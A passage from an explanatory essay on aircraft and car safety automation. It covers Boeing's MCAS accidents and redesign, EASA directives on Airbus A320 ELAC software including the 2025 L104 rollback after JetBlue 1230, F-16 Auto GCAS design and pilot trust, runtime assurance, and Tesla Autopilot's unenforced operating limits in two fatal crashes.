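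One MCAS activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5° in about ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had MCAS bypass this feature because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

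On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21° too high. Indonesian investigators found that a repair company had miscalibrated the vane before the airline installed it. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered with nose-up trim more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

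A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty vane the previous evening. They turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches and continued to Jakarta. The switches could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but pilots had to recognise that they needed them while the stick shaker and other false warnings were active. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

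On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left vane jumped to about 75°, while the right vane showed about 15°. This crew did use the cut-out switches. With the motor off, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel in the cockpit, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. Electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while the American and French investigators thought a bird had probably struck the vane.

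Comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack vanes would have exposed the fault on both accident flights. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as a "major" failure, one category below the A330's false pitch-down, because it assumed pilots would quickly trim against it. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alerts a faulty vane would set off. Airbus and EASA had made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond if an A330 lost its airspeed data.

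### Whether MCAS was envelope protection

Boeing said MCAS existed to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s and meet the rule on column forces. It rejected the label "anti-stall system", which many news reports used. By this account, MCAS was not envelope protection, because it enforced no maximum angle of attack and a pilot could still stall the aircraft. European test pilots later flew the MAX with MCAS disabled, and EASA reported that the aircraft remained stable.

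An international panel of aviation regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019, however, thought MCAS could count as a stall protection system, depending on how the aircraft behaved near the stall without it. If an aircraft needs a function like MCAS to have acceptable stall characteristics, the regulator has reason to apply the stricter requirements for stall protection.

MCAS was meant to work more like the Boeing 777's artificial column forces than like an Airbus hard limit. It effectively made the column heavier as the aircraft neared a stall, much as a soft limit would. But when a sensor gave a false reading, repeated activations could move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not hold the nose up with the column. MCAS then no longer met the condition for a soft limit, which is that the pilot can overpower it.

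### The MCAS redesign

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020, with three main changes:

- The flight computers compare both vanes. If these differ by more than 5.5°, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot control the pitch with the column alone.

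With two vanes, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is correct, so they have to switch the function off. The comparison would also miss two vanes frozen at the same angle. The other changes cover that case, because a single false activation would make the column heavy but the pilots could still fly the aircraft.

### Dropping a protection or acting on bad data

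Designers have to choose how much disagreement between sensors the software will tolerate. A low tolerance makes the software drop its protection more often, sometimes because of a brief fault, while a high tolerance makes it act on false data more often. The A330's airspeed check detected the false readings on Air France 447 and correctly left normal law, after which the pilots stalled the aircraft. On Qantas 72, the computers stayed in normal law too long and pitched the aircraft down. No tolerance setting would have helped on Lufthansa 1829 as long as the two frozen vanes agreed.

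The damage from a false command depends largely on its size, its duration and the aircraft's height. On Qantas 72, each command lasted only two or three seconds. Below 500 feet, angle of attack protection activates only after a high reading has lasted two seconds, so a spike of less than a second cannot trigger it. MCAS had no such safeguard and could keep adding nose-down trim soon after take-off.

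Reducing a protection's authority makes it less dangerous when the sensor data are false but less effective when they are true. For example, the captain of Colgan Air 3407 overpowered the Q400's stick pusher during a real stall. Boeing could accept this trade-off more easily with MCAS than Airbus could with angle of attack protection. The MAX can fly safely without MCAS, so switching it off at the first serious sensor disagreement causes little loss of safety. An Airbus that drops its protection loses the hard limit its pilots have learned to rely on.

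## How faulty protections are corrected in service

Engineers sometimes discover a fault in a protection that thousands of aircraft already carry. Regulators must then decide whether those aircraft may keep flying and under what conditions. They make the decision binding through airworthiness directives. In the European Union, anyone who operates an aircraft must comply with the directives that apply to it.

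Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX until Boeing had redesigned MCAS, but they can often avoid this. A correction in service may instead go through these steps:

1. A crew reports an occurrence, or the manufacturer's engineers find a weakness by analysis.
2. The manufacturer writes a temporary restriction, such as a new limit in the flight manual, and the regulator makes it mandatory.
3. If an earlier version of the equipment does not have the fault, airlines go back to it.
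4. The manufacturer develops a correction, and the regulator revises the directive to accept it.

The Airbus A320 family has had two such cases since 2019, both involving its elevator aileron computers (ELACs). Each aircraft has two ELACs, which control the elevators and ailerons and run envelope protection software. Airbus numbers the software standards in sequence, so L103 replaced L102.

### A narrower loading range for the A320neo

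In 2019, Airbus found a weakness in the L102 software on the A321neo, a longer version of the A320 with newer engines, before it had caused any known incident. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0171* (2019), an analysis showed that the nose could rise too far in certain conditions and during specific manoeuvres, which could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft. EASA gave airlines 30 days to add operational limitations to the flight manual and inform their pilots.

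Two weeks later, EASA restricted the A320neo as well. Analysis and laboratory tests had shown that its angle of attack protection, which is meant to prevent a stall, worked less well in some configurations during specific manoeuvres. *Airworthiness Directive 2020-0125* (2020), which replaced the first A320neo order, describes the condition as "never encountered during operations". EASA thought it could cause an excessive pitch attitude and possibly increase the crew's workload. The agency let the aircraft keep flying but narrowed the permitted range for its centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft's weight balances.

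Balance matters because an aircraft tends to lower its nose by itself when its angle of attack rises, and this tendency weakens as the weight moves back. Its strength is proportional to how far the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, the position at which the tendency would vanish. If that distance is 20% of the wing's chord, moving the centre of gravity back by 5% of the chord weakens the tendency by a quarter. The flight computers must then do more to stop the nose from rising. The restriction therefore probably removed the rearmost part of the permitted centre of gravity range, although EASA leaves the figures to Airbus's flight manual revisions.

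The new limit was legally binding, but nothing in the aircraft enforced it. Airline staff can comply because they calculate the aircraft's balance before departure and can move bags or passengers. They do not have to recognise a warning or find a procedure within seconds, as the crew of Air France 447 had to. A written limit is a much better substitute for a weakened hard limit when people can comply with it on the ground.

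Airbus then developed the L103 software, which let the A320neo fly with a new centre-of-gravity range. Under the 2020 directive, an airline could remove the temporary restriction once the flight manual contained the range for L103. EASA did not require this change, so an airline could either update the computers or keep the older software and load the aircraft more carefully to stay within the narrower range. The FAA also required a flight manual limitation for two A320neo models.

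Regulators had combined manual changes and new software on the A320 family before. A 2005 American directive required a flight manual revision and newer ELACs. According to the US Department of Transportation, a later rule ended those requirements by requiring another ELAC standard, L97+, which better detected blocked angle-of-attack vanes.

### What L104 was meant to improve

L104, the standard that airlines later had to remove, was mainly meant to keep more protection available after failures, and it was not the remedy for the 2019 problem. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents L104 as a voluntary improvement beyond the certification requirements and does not mention that problem.

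One new function limits how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law when the flaps and slats are retracted. According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, the maximum pitch depends on altitude and on whether the pilot keeps pulling the stick back or returns it to neutral. The function can only delay a stall, because it limits the angle of the nose above the horizon rather than the angle of attack.

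The other main function keeps the normal protections working if the aircraft loses both yaw dampers, which steady its side-to-side motion, or both flight augmentation computers, which control the dampers. The cockpit still displays "alternate law" because the protections may be less effective. Under the older software, either double failure removed the protections, and AirAsia 8501 lost its protection in a similar way.

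L104 addressed a weakness that fatal accidents had exposed. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports about one significant upset every two years on the company's aircraft. The new functions would therefore seldom have to act, but any new fault in the ELAC software would be present on every flight.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320, was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened as one ELAC took over from the other.

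The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. Height loss is a poor measure of the danger to people in the cabin. An aircraft that goes from level flight to 0 g descends only 16 feet in the first second, but anyone without a seat belt is already floating. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further problems.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the fault report that JetBlue sent to the FAA. The report lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2. Technicians used the flight recorder data to identify that computer as the cause and replaced it. The replacement returned the aircraft to service, but it would not help if every computer with the same software had the same weakness.

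### The emergency rollback

On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to replace L104 with an earlier standard, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus warned in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. EASA made the change mandatory the same day with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at the end of 29 November. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft to a maintenance base.

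EASA skipped the full consultation that normally precedes a directive. The FAA did the same under a US law that lets agencies act without prior public comment when seeking it would be impracticable or against the public interest. In 2019, airlines had 30 days to adopt the new limits. This deadline was shorter because the fault could have led to structural failure and an aircraft had already pitched down.

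ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. That is just over half of the A320-family fleet of more than 11,300 given in reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. About two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a software change of roughly two hours, while hundreds of others might need new hardware. The American share was smaller. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, of which the agency estimated that about 550, or 27%, might need the work. Airlines may have adopted L104 unevenly, or the early worldwide figure may have been too high.

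The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 without parts. The rollback was quick because Airbus had an approved earlier standard that it considered free of the fault. A manufacturer whose first version of a protection is faulty has no earlier standard to return to.

The rollback also removed the improvements in L104. An aircraft that lost both flight augmentation computers would again lose its protections, and a pilot in alternate law could again raise the nose without a limit. EASA in effect accepted a known weakness that matters after other failures to remove one that could move the elevators on an otherwise normal flight. This was reasonable even before anyone had proved the cause, because crews already had procedures for alternate law but could do little to prevent a sudden elevator movement.

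### The solar radiation explanation

Airbus (2025) said publicly that its analysis of the incident showed that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It told airlines that one version of the hardware, ELAC B, is vulnerable to solar flares when it runs L104. Neither statement proves that radiation struck the JetBlue aircraft's computer.

EASA and the FAA were more cautious about the cause. In their emergency directives, they called a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) a "possible contributing factor", citing Airbus's preliminary assessment, and did not mention radiation. In a later notice, EASA linked the incident to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced, but again did not name radiation as the cause.

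Radiation could have such an effect. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory or processor. If the computer stores the number 2 as 00000010, changing the second digit from the left turns it into 01000010, which is 66. Airliner computers often have memory that corrects such errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor.

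Designers therefore also use redundancy. Besides having several channels vote, they can have the software keep three copies of critical data. Daniels did this on the Airbus A380's landing gear system, storing one copy with its 0s and 1s swapped. The software compared the copies, restored a damaged one from the others and recorded how often this happened.

Software can thus make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation even when its hardware stays the same. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, without enough protection for its data, but he acknowledges that the cause is still guesswork. He also suspects that such upsets are common at cruising altitude and that most designs withstand them. If he is right, the main fault is in the design, and waiting for solar activity to fall would not have made L104 safe.

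The public statements also don't make clear who is responsible for the software. Thales makes the computer but told Reuters that the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility (report by Tim Hepher).

The NTSB was still investigating in late August 2026, according to an independent search site's copy of the investigation record, NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025). Thales examined the ELACs with NTSB investigators present, and other manufacturers received further components for functional testing and possible data recovery. The NTSB has reported Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software but has not published a probable cause.

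### The revised directive

EASA proposed a permanent replacement for the emergency directive in April 2026, took comments for two weeks and issued it on 8 July. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), affected aircraft still may not use L104. But airlines may now install L103+ or any later ELAC that Airbus's approved instructions allow, unless that version is prohibited. A corrected successor to L104 could therefore enter service without another change to the directive.

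EASA banned L104 from only some A320-family aircraft. According to Airbus's instructions of November 2025, the affected aircraft are neo models with L104 and older models that combine L104 with either sharklets (tall upturned wingtips) or a particular setting of the wing load-reduction function. The regulators do not explain the distinction, but it may come from differences in structural margin, since their concern is an elevator movement that overloads the aircraft.

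An older A320 without these features may keep L104, but its owner may not fit sharklets without changing the software, because this would create one of the affected combinations. A software standard can be acceptable on one aircraft and prohibited on another of the same model, so the airline needs an accurate record of each aircraft's wingtips as well as its computers.

### Matching software, manuals and training

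The directive of July 2026 identifies the prohibited computers by part number, which makes the record easier to check. Under Airbus's rollback instructions, technicians first read the part numbers of both ELACs. If they can load the software directly, they do so on one computer at a time, reading its software number again before moving to the other. On some aircraft they have to exchange the computers instead. Airlines report the result to Airbus within a week, and Airbus revises the operating documents for that aircraft.

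The flight manual also has to match the software, and EASA required airlines to amend it within seven days of the new directive taking effect. A mismatch could undo the earlier correction too. The L102 standard had led to the limitations on the A321neo in 2019, and EASA had required any airline that installed L102 later to add those limitations before the next flight. If Airbus had needed to go back past L103 to L102, airlines would have had to add the limitations again.

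Pilots face the same problem when an airline's aircraft carry different standards. Early in 2026, Airbus was still promoting the pitch limit in alternate law and reported that 20% of the A320 family had it and none of its A330s did. It encourages airlines to install its improvements even if only some of their aircraft can take them, because it considers the safety benefit greater than the drawback of a mixed fleet. The argument is sound as long as crews do not learn to rely on the new limit. A pilot who moves between two A320s and sees "alternate law" on both may have a pitch limit on only one, so stall recovery training has to work for both aircraft.

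## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Airbus's hard limits do not account for the ground ahead, as the crash at Habsheim showed. The US Air Force has equipped many of its F-16 fighters with a system that does, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It does not intervene on most flights, but if the aircraft is about to hit terrain, the system takes control, steers the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot.

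Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without noticing the danger in time. Fighter pilots can become disoriented, or lose consciousness from the high load factor in a tight turn. Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

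In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). He could not respond to the cockpit voice telling him to pull up, or to his instructor, who shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An advisory or soft limit could not have saved him, because both need a conscious pilot.

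### From terrain data to recovery

Auto GCAS repeats the following steps during the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and the height of the ground from a stored digital map.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, raised by a safety buffer.
4. If the path meets the raised terrain, it alerts the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
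5. As soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain, it ends the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

In step 2, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery, not its current path, so a pilot can dive straight at a hillside without triggering the system as long as a 5 g pull would still clear the hillside.

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could check it thoroughly before anyone relied on it, and pilots recognise it because they learn to fly it themselves. But the system cannot turn the aircraft away from a ridge too steep to climb over. Designers of similar systems for less powerful aircraft have considered three or more escape manoeuvres, and one common approach is for the system to wait until only one of them would still work before acting.

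### Three ordered requirements

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because Auto GCAS can save a pilot only in a rare emergency, but it could injure or obstruct one on any flight.

Under the first requirement, the recovery must not damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit that could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

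The second requirement concerns nuisance activations, which occur when the system works as designed but intervenes unnecessarily or too early. To prevent them, Auto GCAS has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The third requirement means that it must act while recovery is still possible. Together, these two requirements define the period in which it may act.

Engineers measured this period in a 1995 study. Pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They rated the timing of the recovery and their anxiety. The engineers defined "time available" as the time left before an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They used the pilots' choices to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds, and counted any activation with less time available as nuisance-free.

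Earlier designers used height above the ground instead of time. The example below shows why height works poorly. It assumes that an F-16 is flying at 450 knots with its wings level and reaches 5 g immediately.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds beforehand | Highest nuisance-free trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 70 ft | 200 ft | 270 ft |
| 30° | 590 ft | 570 ft | 1,160 ft |
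| 60° | 2,110 ft | 990 ft | 3,100 ft |

A fixed trigger at 1,160 feet would suit the 30° dive, but it would interrupt the pilot about eight seconds too early in the 10° dive and act too late to prevent a crash in the 60° dive.

A recovery also has to be forceful to be nuisance-free. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires that the system use the largest command allowed and that the aircraft's lowest point just touch the edge of the protected zone above the ground. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be planning to pull up.

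### The size of the buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the map, the navigation data and the predicted path, but it also makes the system activate earlier. In the 10° dive, the aircraft descends at about 130 feet per second, so a 200-foot buffer uses up the whole 1.5 seconds. In the 60° dive, the same buffer uses only 0.3 seconds. The conflict is therefore greatest in low flying at shallow angles, which fighter pilots have to practise.

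Suppose the errors shift the lowest point of a recovery up or down with a standard deviation of 50 feet. Suppose also that on ordinary low passes, an immediate recovery at the riskiest moment would clear the ground by an average of 300 feet, with a standard deviation of 80 feet. If both are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

| Buffer | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies | Interruptions per 10,000 ordinary low passes |
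|---|---|---|
| 50 ft | 159 | 9 |
| 100 ft | 23 | 62 |
| 150 ft | 1 | 304 |
| 200 ft | Fewer than 1 | 1,056 |

Increasing the buffer from 100 to 150 feet prevents about 21 more collisions per 1,000 emergencies but makes interruptions five times as frequent. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If the extra interruptions led just over 2% of them to do so, the larger buffer would cause more collisions than it prevented, because those pilots would have no protection. This is the practical argument for ranking nuisance prevention above collision avoidance.

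The figures in the example are invented, but there is a real risk that pilots will switch the system off. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false recovery would probably be enough to cause this. The designers gave pilots a choice of two buffers. The "norm" mode is for most flying, while the "min" mode gives less protection but permits lower flight without interruptions.

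### Flight tests

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, AFRL's testing had covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by autumn 2010. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, the failure rate under test conditions is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the recovery works once it starts, but it does not show how often Auto GCAS would interrupt ordinary flying. The number of flights without an unnecessary activation is more relevant to that question.

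Another widely quoted figure, 98%, comes from the designers' aim of preventing up to 98% of historical accidents, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. It measures how many past accidents the design covers and is little guide to how often the equipment will work. Hobbs and colleagues, however, call it the system's reliability and say that knowing it increased test pilots' trust.

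### Studies of pilot trust

Lyons and colleagues from AFRL, NASA and other institutions interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. The pilots cared most about the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued having seen it work, its familiar recovery manoeuvre, and the two arrows, called chevrons, that move towards each other on the head-up display as an activation approaches. The chevrons let pilots see the boundary coming, which Sullenberger could not do when software reduced his inputs above the Hudson.

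Lyons and colleagues also warned that pilots might trust Auto GCAS too much. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, but pilots who expect the system to intervene may fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly.

A larger study followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises its results:

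| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust grew as pilots learned how the system behaved and heard about the aircraft it had saved. The cockpit video of the Arizona student became well known among pilots. Instructors also had pilots start the same recovery manually, which let them feel the manoeuvre before an emergency.

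The study cannot separate these influences, and fewer pilots took part each year. Trust also rose despite a new kind of nuisance activation that worried pilots in the second year. By the third year, engineers had a correction on the way, and pilots could predict the problem and work around it. Occasional nuisance activations therefore need not destroy trust if pilots understand their cause.

By the third year, pilots were also using the chevrons in strafing, in which they dive to fire at ground targets. This may be a sensible use of a good display, but it is close to the behaviour that Lyons and colleagues warned about, so the pilots' very high trust in the safety system may have a drawback.

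### Aircraft saved and gaps in coverage

In its latest official count, which runs to July 2020, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a later figure of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the F-22s was flying in cloud over Alaska in June 2020 when its pilot became disoriented, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

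Auto GCAS acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. An activation outside deliberate low flying is therefore evidence that something was wrong, although nobody can prove that every one of these pilots would otherwise have crashed.

Auto GCAS is a hard limit for an unconscious pilot but closer to a soft limit for a conscious one, who can interrupt the recovery or switch the system off. This works well when the pilot has lost consciousness but less well when the pilot is disoriented, because a disoriented pilot may mistake the recovery for an error and fight it, as the captain of Colgan Air 3407 fought the stick pusher.

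The "do no harm" and "do not impede" requirements also prevent Auto GCAS from acting in some situations where an aircraft could hit the ground. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the angle of attack is too high or the aircraft is too slow. The pilot receives a notice if speed is too low for a recovery. Under these exclusions, Auto GCAS would not have helped an aircraft as slow as the A320 at Habsheim. It also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, for which AFRL developed a separate system.

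### Collisions that the system could cause

The FAA sponsored a study of how to certify Auto GCAS for small civil aircraft, although its conclusions are not FAA policy. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, distinguish nuisance activations from erroneous ones, which result from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. An erroneous recovery could steer a safe aircraft into danger. Citing the 737 MAX, they argue that it is not enough to show how many collisions a system prevents. They use a risk ratio:

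R = (collisions outside its coverage + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without it

Suppose 100 aircraft would have crashed without Auto GCAS. If 20 of these crashes are outside its coverage, it fails to prevent another four, and it causes one new crash, then R is 25/100, or 0.25. Any value below 1 means fewer crashes overall. LeClair and colleagues still want stricter limits on the crashes the system causes than on those it fails to prevent, because the crashes it causes would kill people who had been in no danger.

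The proposed limit on nuisance activations is one per 1,000 flight hours in cruise over mountains, but one per ten hours in continuous flight at the minimum clearance above such terrain. Erroneous activations that create a risk of collision should occur less than once per 100,000 hours en route and less than once per 10,000 hours near airports.

LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental system for 61.3 hours over 53 flights. They report few nuisance activations but also critical deficiencies in the software. The trials were far too short to confirm failure rates. Confirming even a rate of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours without one. LeClair and colleagues accept that flight tests alone cannot establish the failure rates and call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

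### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of a more general design called runtime assurance. Its main parts are:

- a primary controller, which does the job and may be too complex to verify, meaning that engineers cannot show that it always meets its safety requirements;
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary;
- a recovery function, which can bring the system back to safety;
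- a switch, which gives control to the recovery function when the monitor detects danger.

On the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, although engineers hope to use the same arrangement to limit learned controllers. The standards body ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for using this arrangement in aircraft systems with complex functions.

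Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers have to verify only the simple parts: the monitor, switch and recovery function. If these work for any command the primary controller might give, a manufacturer can update that controller without repeating the whole safety case. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the primary controller, and that designers should avoid it where a simple controller would do, because it adds cost and more components that can fail.

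The monitor cannot simply check whether the system has broken a rule yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the car's speed and a its greatest braking deceleration, the car is safe only while:

d ≥ v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 100 mph and decelerating at 8 m/s² needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to apply the brakes before the car gets closer than that to an obstacle. For simple systems like this, engineers can calculate the whole safe region in advance. An F-16 over mountains has too many possible combinations of speed, attitude and terrain, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery during the flight.

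Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's commands with its own all at once, whereas an Airbus hard limit restricts the pilot's inputs continuously. Runtime assurance can also be more gradual, changing each command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies such a method to the VISTA F-16, a research aircraft.

Both forms depend on three conditions:

- **The system must be able to measure its state and the danger.** Auto GCAS can compare its altitude with a map, but only while its navigation works and the map is accurate. If it loses the necessary data, it has to switch itself off.
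- **The recovery must be predictable.** Engineers know how an F-16 with enough speed responds to a 5 g pull. They cannot rely on the same prediction near a stall, which is one reason Auto GCAS stays inactive there.
- **There must be enough time to recover.** The monitor needs time to detect the danger, and the recovery function needs time to reach a condition the vehicle can safely maintain, which for an aircraft may be a climb or a circle above the terrain.

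## Written and enforced limits on driver assistance

Auto GCAS switches itself off when it lacks the data or the speed for a safe recovery. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system for cars, stayed available for years on roads that Tesla's manual excluded, although the car could usually detect what kind of road it was on.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on SAE's scale, so it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla described Autopilot's operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) in the owner's manual and left it to drivers to stay within those conditions.

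### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the car's driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The board also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let him use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

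| Subject | Tesla's instructions in the manual | What the software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Highways and limited-access roads | Any road with lane markings that the car could detect |
| City streets, or roads with cyclists and pedestrians | Do not use the cruise control | Cruise at up to 45 mph if the car could not detect a speed limit |
| Hands on the wheel | At all times | Above 45 mph, one to five minutes without hands before the first warning |

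Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. US Highway 27A has four lanes and a median, but it also has ordinary junctions. Tesla made clear elsewhere in the manual that it meant highways with ramps, but a driver who read only the main warning, about "highways and limited-access roads", could have concluded that US Highway 27A qualified. Many pilots misread the old flight manual wording on manoeuvring speed in a similar way.

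The NTSB calls these instructions "soft constraints", but nothing in the controls resisted a driver who ignored them, so they were advisory limits.

The software already sorted roads by type, using commercial map data. The driver had earlier taken State Road 24, which has no central divider, where the software capped the car's speed at 5 mph above the limit. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed up to 90 mph. The driver set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, less than two minutes before the crash. Tesla used the map data only to cap the speed, though it could have used the same data to restrict Autopilot to limited-access roads.

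Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and went on to sound a chime six times. Each time, a touch on the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. The NTSB considered touching the wheel a poor measure of attention, because a driver can do it without looking at the road.

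In September 2016, Tesla shortened the warning times and began disabling Autosteer for an hour, or until the next restart, after a driver ignored three warnings. Drivers could still turn on Autosteer wherever the car detected adequate lane markings.

### The recommendation to enforce the domain

In 2017 the NTSB issued recommendation H-17-41, which asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that limit driver assistance systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". The board can investigate and recommend, but it cannot order a manufacturer to change a design. By January 2020 it had classified the other five companies' responses as acceptable, but Tesla had not officially responded.

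The board also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles in the United States, to develop a way to check that carmakers had added these safeguards. The agency replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) had already closed an inquiry into Autopilot prompted by the Williston crash. According to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer blames limitations*, the agency found no defect trend and pointed to the information in Tesla's manuals and to Tesla's driver monitoring. At that stage, the regulator in effect accepted an advisory limit.

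### The Delray Beach crash

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a semitrailer crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. As in the Williston crash, the trailer tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a road much like the one at Williston, with two lanes in each direction, a median and no access control.

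The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed of 69 mph, the first warning was due after about 25 seconds. Five miles of this road had 34 side roads and driveways, so a car at that speed would pass one about every eight seconds, or about three before its driver received a warning. A UN rule on lane-keeping systems, adopted around the time of the Williston report, called for a warning after 15 seconds, which would also have been too late.

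Tesla told the NTSB that its collision warning and automatic braking were not designed to respond to crossing traffic. The manual's road limit therefore reflected something the car could not do, unlike the angles that define an aircraft upset, which are conventions. If Autosteer had been unavailable on US 441, the driver would have had to steer and would probably have watched the road. The board thought an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

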